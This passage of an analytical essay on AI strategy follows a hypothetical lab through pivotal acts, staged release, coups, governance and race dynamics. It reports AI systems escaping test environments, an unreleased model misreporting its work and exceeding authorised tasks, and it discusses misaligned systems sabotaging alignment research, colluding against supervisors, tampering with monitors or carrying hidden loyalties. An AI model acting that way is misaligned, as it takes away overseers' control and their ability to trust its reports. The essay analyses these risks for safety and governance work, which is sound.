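That is slightly worse than if Alder had never had the plan. To break even, Alder needs about a 39 per cent chance of acting in time.

A critic commenting on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* replied that a project might still be right to intend a pivotal act even if the intention causes problems. That is true, and if Alder had a 60 per cent chance of acting in time, its plan would reduce the risk. But anyone proposing a pivotal act has to include the rival's reaction when estimating the effect on risk.

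Critch still favors large changes, but he prefers a pivotal process, in which many institutions each carry out a part. His example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet would be much more secure, and a network of devices would be ready to use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act for one company to impose this system on the world, but the change would cause less alarm if several states and companies designed, built and installed the parts separately.

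In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had written about burning GPUs to be frank that such plans are frightening, and that a vague plan only sounds less frightening. Other readers doubted that the network would work, because a monitor able to recognise rogue AI would have to be a complicated computer system, which a rogue AI could probably hack. An emitter might in practice be a missile, so a false alarm would mean firing one, perhaps into another country.

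Yudkowsky's questions show that Critch's example would need a great deal of coercion, but not that a single AI project should do the coercing. Governments already have legal powers to inspect buildings and seize equipment, and they can negotiate with one another about how to use them. However, this would take far more time than any company's current lead provides. If Alder proposes such talks only after finishing its system, Birch will launch long before the talks begin.

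A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* thought that searching for a single act was the wrong approach. Engineers make a nuclear plant safe by adding protection at many points and stopping failures from spreading. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but nobody would design a plant around that. Another commenter replied that AGI is too new for general lessons about complex systems to help much, and that many vaguely helpful measures may never add up to safety. Anyone who prefers many layers of protection should therefore be able to say how much danger each one removes.

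### Karnofsky's nearcast

Karnofsky set out a more gradual plan in 2022. He calls it a nearcast because it covers what people should do if AI powerful enough to transform society arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. In his scenario, an imaginary company called Magma expects to be able to build such a system within a year. It has between six months and two years to take precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy one. An international agency, also imaginary, tracks AI projects and tries to stop dangerous ones.

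In the first phase, Magma does not yet have a powerful system it can trust. It works on alignment and security, and makes deals with other developers. For example, rivals might take a stake in Magma, which would give them less reason to race against it. Magma and the agency also decide case by case which findings to share. They may tell everyone about a common security hole, but give only cautious developers the findings that would also help someone build a more powerful system.

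The second phase begins when Magma has systems that are powerful and very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Magma uses them to reduce the danger from everyone else, and to help build stronger aligned systems so that careful developers stay ahead. The third phase begins once misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat. Some people and governments may still try to seize power with AI. Karnofsky would mostly leave existing governments in place and let the world as a whole decide how to improve them.

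Most of the work that would help Alder belongs to the second phase, and security is the part closest to what today's models can do. The system would look for holes in important software and write repairs, but the software's owners would have to install them. Suppose Alder finds 1,000 serious holes on the first day, and owners fix half of the remaining ones each month. About 700 would still be open when Alder's half-month ends, and about 16 after six months. Attackers can also learn from each published repair where to look on machines that do not have it yet.

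Alder's system could also look for dangerous AI projects, perhaps by examining the records of companies that rent out computing power. Karnofsky suggests that AI chips could have features that let others monitor their use or shut them down. Alder does not have the access all of this needs, and an aligned system would not be enough to get it. False alarms would also be common. If the system checked 10,000 projects of which ten were dangerous, caught nine of the ten, and wrongly flagged one per cent of the rest, about 100 of its 109 alarms would be false. Inspectors could follow up that many alarms, but a network that automatically destroyed the flagged equipment would be a disaster.

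The agency could do that inspecting, and Alder could lend it the system to help. In Karnofsky's plan, the agency's main strength is its reputation for good advice, which governments usually follow. But Birch might well refuse an inspector built by its closest competitor. A commenter on *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* points to a possible solution in the *AI 2027* scenario, where American and Chinese AIs jointly design another AI whose first duty is to enforce a treaty between them. However, the Chinese system in that version is misaligned, and a jointly designed enforcer can be trusted only as far as each side is able to find what the other has hidden in it.

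If these measures fail, Karnofsky thinks the agency might recommend that governments suppress dangerous projects, with cyberattacks or the threat of military force if necessary. His gradual plan therefore includes something like a pivotal act as a fallback, carried out by governments. He would treat using a system with a real chance of being catastrophically misaligned as a last resort, and warns that people are naturally biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first.

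The nearcast makes favourable assumptions. Magma and the agency both mean well and trust each other, and even the low estimate of Magma's lead is longer than Alder's four months. Even so, two researchers who extended the nearcast put Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI at 25 per cent and 56 per cent. In December 2026, the leading companies have shorter leads than Magma, and no international agency has the authority or reputation that Karnofsky describes.

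### Letting the system do the alignment research

Alder could also use its system for alignment research. The research might produce a technique that is cheaper and easier to check, which Birch would be more willing to adopt, or one that still works on much more capable future systems. Alder could do this work internally, so it would not have to persuade anyone else before starting.

OpenAI announced a plan of this kind in 2023. Thubron reported in *AI smarter than people could cause the extinction of the human race* that the company wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. It set aside 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured and gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems. OpenAI disbanded the team working on it in 2024, but the idea has persisted. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports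 that the company expects AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, alongside its staff.

A project could use its first system for alignment research even if that system would not be safe in every possible job. The system would have to do honest research under close supervision, and people would have to be able to catch it if it did not. This partly answers the objection that a project needs an aligned AI before it can trust an AI to work on alignment. But a misaligned system doing this research would have an unusually good opportunity to do harm. It could leave a subtle flaw in the technique that its successors will depend on, or falsely report that a promising method had failed.

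Alder's staff would have to check the results, and some results are much easier to check than others. Arbital discusses an AI that can only produce mathematical proofs, which a simple program checks and then discards. People could use this AI safely without trusting it, because they would learn only whether a theorem they had chosen is provable. But nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would make the world safe, and no such checker exists for the questions that matter to Alder, such as whether good behaviour in tests will continue in a new situation.

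This affects both how well AI can do the work and how far people can trust it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents write open-ended research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected them. Better models may change that result quickly, and the researchers plan to repeat the test. But a paper can satisfy reviewers and still be wrong, and alignment researchers disagree about which results count as progress.

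Alder could have other AIs criticise the system's work, or keep some tests secret so that the system cannot learn to pass them. Karnofsky warns that AIs meant to check each other might cooperate against their supervisors instead, and that people may be unable to judge a technical dispute between them. He also worries that these problems may not appear until the systems are too capable to correct. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky similarly expects that many of the problems of superintelligence will not appear at all in systems weak enough to study safely.

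A long chain of systems, each aligning the next, adds a further risk. If every step has a 95 per cent chance of preserving alignment, the chance that it survives ten steps is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Alignment is much more likely to survive the chain if each system is better than the last at checking its successor. If the chance of failure starts at 5 per cent and halves at every step, alignment survives all ten steps about 90 per cent of the time. Much therefore depends on whether checking improves faster than the systems become harder to check. AISI's findings on monitoring suggest that checking is currently falling behind.

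Even if Alder could trust its system to do research, the system might not save much time. Suppose it does four-fifths of the work ten times as fast as people could, while the other fifth still needs human judgement. The whole project then goes about 3.6 times as fast, and Alder's half-month yields about as much research as its staff would otherwise do in just under two months. That much research could improve an existing technique, but it probably would not produce a new one. The system could also speed up capabilities research, and Alder's managers would have to prevent that while Birch was catching up.

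### Whether an aligned system is enough

The plans so far assume that if the powerful systems are aligned, the worst of the danger is over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could still lose control of the world without any AI rebelling. It says that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient", and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

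The argument begins with how people keep institutions working in their interest. They do this partly on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The rest of their influence comes from economies and states needing them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

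If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that replaces them. This can happen even if each company's AI is perfectly aligned and does just what its managers want, because the managers want to stay in business. Tax revenue then comes from AI profits instead of wages, so governments need their citizens less. The companies that gain can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

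People might not become poorer at first. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60 per cent to 6 per cent. Total wages stay the same, but wage earners go from directing most of the economy to directing a small part of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford what they need.

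The argument has gaps because, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out, scenarios like this one assume that technical progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Millions of job losses would be hard to miss, and while people could still vote, they could choose to tax AI profits or slow the change. Many would also own shares in the companies that gained. Kulveit and colleagues expect such responses to weaken as economic power shifts, because money also affects politics and culture. That is plausible, but people might win that struggle, particularly if they act while governments still depend on their work.

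By this argument, Alder's deployment could succeed technically and still go badly. If Alder ends the acute risk period by making its aligned system available to every business, it may speed up the change that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Alder cannot solve this by improving its technique, because every system already does what its operator wants.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman raise a different doubt about alignment in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026). They write that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot (NDTV Profit, 2026).

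Developers can keep the power to reject an aligned system's plans but lose the ability to use it well, even though the system does what they intend and would presumably stop when told to. Suppose Alder's system proposes a plan with 10,000 steps for securing the world's power grids. Alder's leaders can reject it, but they cannot foresee most of its effects, and everything they know about it comes from the system. If they approve every plan because the last hundred worked, their control is only formal. An aligned system would try to explain itself honestly, but some plans may have no explanation that a person could follow in the time available.

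Altman and Brockman make their claim in one sentence of a short statement and offer no evidence for it. Like Yudkowsky's rule, the claim supports using no more capability than the job requires, but the two positions differ on how much that is. If Yudkowsky is right that only a very powerful system can stop the others, a system that people fully understand may be too weak for a pivotal act.

### Resilience in place of a single deployment

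Kapoor and colleagues would not build a strategy around one system. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. On this view, alignment is only one of several defences, and they argue that resilience, the most neglected of these, must become central. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harmful uses and failures of AI and to recover from them.

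This approach is attractive because it reduces the risk no matter which project builds the dangerous system. Suppose five projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 41 per cent. Making one of them perfectly safe would lower the total to 34 per cent. Better defences that halved each project's chance of causing a catastrophe would lower it to 23 per cent, without making any of the systems more aligned.

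Some people at OpenAI now hold a similar view. Wojciech Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the company's early team thought making AI benefit society depended primarily on solving alignment, but now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit he wrote this for, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for resilience. It is starting with biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Much of the biological work would help against any pathogen, for example by cleaning indoor air and detecting outbreaks early.

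Such work may need public or charitable money. *Preparing for Launch*, from the American think tank IFP, warns that the risks AI imposes on the public could far exceed companies' private incentives to prevent misuse. It also criticises AI safety researchers for focusing on keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading and paying too little attention to what to do if they spread anyway.

Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures to control a superintelligence could make matters much worse if AI turns out to behave like earlier technologies. A pivotal act is an extremely drastic measure. If Alder disabled its rivals' chips to prevent a catastrophe that was never going to happen, it would have needlessly attacked several companies and perhaps a foreign state.

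Their case is weaker if the danger comes from a system that ignores the rules. Kapoor and colleagues cite medicine as an example of institutions slowing AI down, since a new drug must still go through years of clinical trials however quickly AI discovers it. But neither a misaligned system nor a person using AI to make a pathogen has to wait for trials. Slow institutions may therefore delay vaccines and software repairs more than attacks. Zaremba notes that societies took decades to make electricity safe, and AI is moving much faster.

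Faster institutions would also make Alder's system more useful. It might spend its half-month designing cheap air filters, or rewriting the software of hospitals that cannot afford a security team. Factories would then have to make the filters, and the hospitals would have to test and install the software, which could take months or years. Governments and charities could start preparing the factories and hospitals now, without knowing which project will finish first or whether its system will be aligned.

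## Releasing the system in stages, and who decides

Alder can release its system in stages, starting with a few supervised copies on isolated servers, then allowing more work, more access and more users as the evidence improves.

| Stage | What Alder can learn | What could go wrong | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted internal use: a few copies on isolated servers | Whether the system does closely checked work honestly | It finds a way out, or hides flaws in its work | Engineers find no sabotage, and hired hackers cannot get out |
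| Wider internal use: many copies, with access to research code and chips | How it behaves on long jobs and alongside other copies | It tampers with its monitors or its successor, or managers misuse it | Complete logs, a review by embedded evaluators, and a successful emergency shutdown drill |
| Selected outside users | How it copes with unfamiliar people and computers | A partner misuses it or lets someone else in | Partners have fixed most of the serious problems it found, and misuse filters survive determined attacks |
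| General release | Rare failures, and uses nobody foresaw | Criminals use it, and rivals learn from its outputs | No further stage, but Alder keeps monitoring and stays ready to withdraw it |
| Withdrawal | What caused the failure, and who had come to depend on the system | Users lose a service they need, and stolen copies keep running | A known cause, a tested repair, and a fresh start in restricted use |

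Alder should write the conditions down before it sees the results. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a common form for such rules. A developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying deployment or development until they are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must not deploy it until it has made sure that customers can't easily get that help. People can agree on such a rule even if they disagree about when a model will reach the capability. But the developer has to notice when a model reaches it, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's July models suggest that a developer may not.

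Each stage should also be only moderately larger than the one before. Suppose Alder's system has done 3,000 tasks without a failure. By the rule of three, it may still fail as often as once in every 1,000 tasks. Alder should therefore be prepared for as many as 30 failures if the next stage has 30,000 tasks, but only about three if it has 3,000. If each stage doubled the total, Alder would reach 96,000 tasks after five more stages.

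This method suits faults that appear at random. A misaligned system might instead behave well until it had enough access to do something drastic, and each stage gives it more access. Before each stage, Alder should therefore test the system with a convincing imitation of the new access, although the system may recognise it as fake.

General release would reveal the most about rare faults, but the failures would then affect real people. A failure that happens once in a million tasks has only a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing in 3,000 tasks, but customers who set ten million tasks a day would encounter it about ten times a day.

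Alder can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with two models on government orders in June 2026, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Even a hosted model may be hard to switch off if hospitals rely on it to guard their networks, so Alder should arrange a substitute before letting them depend on it.

### Why internal use can be the most dangerous stage

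A customer's copy of the system can do harm, but it usually cannot reach Alder's weights, monitoring software or training runs. A copy that does AI research inside Alder may need access to all of these. If that copy is misaligned, it could weaken the monitors, copy itself elsewhere or plant a flaw in its successor. Alder might release the flawed successor to the public after it passed every test.

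A model can be dangerous before it has finished training. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be working offline exploited a weakness in the network and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, against a published target of 30 minutes. In two and a half hours, a thousand copies working ten times as fast as people would do as much work as one person does in about twelve years.

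In an earlier, larger incident, OpenAI agents escaped from a hacking test, compromised outside accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Outsiders see very little of this stage. Customers and independent researchers can't yet use the model and report problems, and the company may not have announced that it exists. Embedded evaluators could help if they saw as much as the staff do, but Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

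### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would create unprecedented cybersecurity risks and make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Attackers could exploit these as easily as defenders could repair them, so Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing.

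TechInformed lists eleven organisations with access to the model: the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software could also use it. The work included searching code for vulnerabilities, testing finished programs without seeing their source code, protecting devices on a network, and staging attacks on an organisation's own systems to find weak points. The additional organisations could also scan open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence*.

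Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and the tests it has been through. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published one for a model it was not selling. The card gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of an unreleased system, though Anthropic had already had the model for more than a month.

Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He seems to mean its lead in the models it sells. Anthropic could still use Mythos for its own research, so it may have lost less of its lead in building the next model. Nobody outside the company can check his estimate, but a four-month delay is as long as Alder's entire lead.

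The delay probably helped defenders, but it was too short for them to fix every hole. If software owners repaired half of the remaining holes each month, about a quarter of those found by early April would still have been open in early June.

The technology blog Tech Trenches, which reported Amodei's post, criticises the restriction. It points out that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. It also places the restriction in a long series of warnings that began in 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2, built by a research team Amodei led, too dangerous to release in full. The blog argues that every such warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits it cannot prove that anyone planned the timing.

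The timing is weak evidence, because a large AI company launches products and raises money so often that almost any warning would fall close to one or the other. Google and Microsoft could also try Mythos Preview and had little reason to exaggerate a competitor's product. Mowshowitz has a more mixed view of Anthropic's general record. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it does not, and that sometimes it has no real choice.

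The complaint about unauthorised access is harder to answer. Suppose 50 organisations have access to Alder's system, and each has a 1 per cent chance per month of letting in an unauthorised user. The chance that at least one does so in a given month is about 40 per cent. Alder could cut off an intruder who was using a stolen account, which it could not do if the weights were stolen, but the intruder might need only a day to find a valuable vulnerability.

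### GPT-6.1 Astra and the 14-day wait

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns. The model had been due out in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), it was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

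GPT-6.1 Astra had these faults, but it was also less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. Users want an assistant that persists, but it may treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get past.

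Anthropic could reduce the danger from Mythos Preview by choosing its users carefully, because it mainly feared what attackers would do with the model. The same approach would have reduced the danger from GPT-6.1 Astra much less, since even a completely honest customer could not stop that model from exceeding its instructions or misreporting its work. OpenAI planned to look for the cause of this behavior while continuing to refine the underlying model, and it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

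A company that shelves a release can still use the model internally. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would limit such use for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier. During this wait, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it may use it for work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and he wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

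The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which a model that nobody yet understands helps to build the next one. Two weeks is less than the month that Alder needs just to check its technique, but it would give evaluators who already work inside the company time to look for obvious problems. The rule would delay only research on capabilities, so Alder could start searching for security holes at once. Even if it delayed all of Alder's work, it would take up only about 15 per cent of the three months that Alder has left after leaks.

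It matters a lot who decides what counts as safety work, because training a model to follow long instructions accurately makes it both easier to control and more useful for research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides this itself, and that Amodei does not say whether anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the new model. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs could do both.

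### Whose orders an aligned system follows

Releasing a powerful system in careful stages can keep it away from criminals and rivals, but the people who run the project have access to it from the first day. If the system is aligned, it does what they intend, which may include seizing power.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group take over a country, including an established democracy. Forethought's summary names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. The argument concerns systems that surpass top human experts in skills such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

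A coup today needs the help of many people, any of whom can refuse or warn others. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing or warning others. The chance that none of them does is about 0.6 per cent. If AI replaces all but five of them, the chance rises to about 77 per cent. Real people influence one another, so the first figure is probably too low, but a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI still removes an important check.

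A project's leaders could also give a system a hidden loyalty, so that it serves its customers normally until the leaders want something else from it. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives the example of autonomous military robots that pass security tests although they are secretly loyal to someone at the company that made the AI. An ordinary alignment test may not catch a hidden loyalty, because the system is doing what its developers intend. If the system helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

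The remaining danger is that a few senior people might be the only ones able to use a system far better than any human at hacking or strategy, and they could use it to gain power step by step until they were ready for a coup. The early stages of a cautious release create this situation, because while Alder keeps its system internal to protect the public, nobody outside has a comparable system to defend themselves with.

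Competition limits how long this can last. If Birch is three months behind, Alder's leaders have three months. An AI company also has no army, so a head of state who controls both the army and the AI is a more immediate danger than a chief executive acting alone. To stage a coup, a company's leaders would probably need allies in government, or AI systems already in military use that are secretly loyal to them. They would also have to rely heavily on their AI, with few people left to check it, which would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to seize power itself.

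Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several stakeholders. They ask governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

A rule against misuse works best if the developers build it into the system before anyone is tempted to break it. Alder could train its system to refuse to help anyone, including Alder's chief executive, take power illegally. The system would still be aligned, since its developers intended the limit, but someone would have to stop the chief executive from ordering a version without the limit. An audit for hidden loyalties needs access to the training data and process, and METR's current terms at Anthropic exclude the design of the models.

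Sharing the system conflicts most directly with security. Project Glasswing is a partial example of sharing, because it gave Anthropic's competitors and dozens of other organisations access to a model that Anthropic could have kept to itself. However, all eleven named partners are based in the United States, and they received access for defensive work that Anthropic had chosen. A better arrangement for Alder might include a regulator and a court-appointed auditor, though this would add a few more places from which the system could leak.

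Buying from several suppliers also makes it more likely that at least one system is compromised, but less likely that all of them are. Suppose each supplier's system has an independent 5 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty. If an army buys from two suppliers, the chance that at least one system is compromised is nearly 10 per cent, but the chance that both are is only 0.25 per cent. This trade-off is worthwhile if the uncompromised system can stop the compromised one.

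### What boards and trusts can stop

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, accusing him of not being consistently candid with it. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A board can therefore have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a disagreement about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*), so the episode does not show how a board would fare if it tried to stop a dangerous system.

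The staff decided that dispute because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI could do their jobs, a future chief executive or board would need them less. Staff would then lose their influence, whether they wanted to protect a chief executive or restrain one.

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation and owns 26 per cent of it. Anthropic adopted its present structure with its share offering in November 2026. That structure combines an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust with a company called Founder LLC, through which seven co-founders vote together.

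| Body | What it can legally stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | Any release, after advice from an internal safety group | The foundation's safety committee can halt a release he approves |
| The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | A release, even of a model that meets OpenAI's own thresholds | Its stated power to halt concerns releases, not internal use |
| The OpenAI Foundation's board | No release by itself, but it can replace every director of the business | Many of its members are also directors of the business |
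| Anthropic's board | Any release or internal use, through its authority over management | No known rule requires managers to bring releases to it |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No release directly, but it can replace four of the seven directors | It cannot run the company or dismiss the chief executive |
| Founder LLC | No release directly, but it has 50.1 per cent of general shareholder votes | It cannot choose the trust's four directors |
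| Anthropic's public shareholders | Nothing, as long as the founders agree among themselves | They cannot outvote Founder LLC |

OpenAI's safety committee has the clearest power to stop a release. It can also require changes to safety procedures, and those changes might affect internal use. But Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that directors who serve on both the foundation's board and the commercial board may find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this by having the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the commercial board without a vote. OpenAI's own staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra and the company shelved it, so the case does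 not show whether the committee would overrule Altman.

Anthropic's trust would need more steps to act. Its trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, would have to persuade the directors they elected to intervene, or replace them with others who would. The board could then instruct or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus rules out any role for the trustees in daily management or in setting strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei. In 2023, when the trust elected one of five directors, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust would not have this power even once it could elect a majority.

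*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026, shortly before the listing, the trust had not filled one of its four board seats. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have overruled the trust's directors if they had tried to stop a release and the others had backed him. The article also reports that the trust was entitled to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This would have given it time to object, but its governing agreement was not public.

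Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's safety and risk committee in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They have experience of large institutions, but to challenge a safety case they would need technical advisers who do not answer to Amodei.

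The founders' votes give some protection against control by one person. Each of the seven has one vote inside Founder LLC, so Amodei cannot decide alone how it votes, but any four founders can, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they cannot form a majority, the company's votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders. Founder control can end in several ways, including the dissolution of Founder LLC. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, it also ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days and another 450 days then pass. These votes elect directors and settle shareholder proposals, but they do not control who can give orders to a model on Anthropic's servers.

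Alder's trustees would need to act quickly. If they took a week to learn of a dangerous plan and agree to act, another week to find new directors, and a few days to hold a board meeting, Alder's half-month of use would be over before the new board gave its first instruction.

Alder could avoid this by requiring two approvals for the system's most dangerous jobs, such as attacking a network or training a successor. One would come from the chief executive and the other from a committee that the chief executive cannot appoint or dismiss. The committee could then stop a job by withholding approval, without having to replace anyone. A person with enough access to the servers, or possibly the system itself, might still remove the software that enforces this rule, so outside evaluators would have to keep checking that the software worked.

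## Pressure from competitors and investors

While a committee withholds approval, Birch catches up, customers try other products, and shareholders see an expensive system earning nothing. Under that pressure, a project may gradually lower its standards without deciding to be reckless.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents a small mathematical model of this process. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Each team has a capability *c*, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

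Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to it, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on the enmity and on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, and its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If the second team holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. It is indifferent between winning and holding back when:

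*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. A more careful leader would lose. If its safety level were 0.5, for example, the second team could win with a level just under 0.4, which is worth more to that team than the 0.25 it would get by holding back. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises the leader's safety to 0.4, and doing both raises it to 0.8. If the two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions, no matter how mild the enmity is.

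Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1 and *e* is 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
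| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

Surprisingly, the teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities. A small cut in safety then wins the race only if the scores are very close, but it adds risk whenever the team would have won anyway. A team that knows its rivals' capabilities can tell whether a small cut would be enough to win. This result is a concern for the AI industry, which publishes benchmark scores every week. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of how well its base models predict text, despite the record's competitive sensitivity, because it wants a common measure of progress on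 which companies could base shared standards. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out such agreements, although they note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

In the original model, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If Alder's technique lowers this to 0.7 units and Birch doesn't have it, Birch can win only with a safety level below 0.7*s* − Δ, and the same reasoning gives *s* = Δ/(*e* − 0.3). Alder's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.5. But if Birch has the technique too, it can compete harder, and the winner's safety is only about 0.29. Keeping the technique secret is therefore better in the model, but only because the losing team never deploys anything. In reality, Birch's system would arrive a few months after Alder's, and its safety would matter too.

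That assumption of a single winner is the model's greatest weakness. The model also assumes that every team has the same enmity, that their capabilities are fixed at the start, and that they know exactly how safe each choice would be. Later models relax some of these assumptions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model and in Gan's, for example, companies respond to what their rivals do, so one company's restraint can encourage another's.

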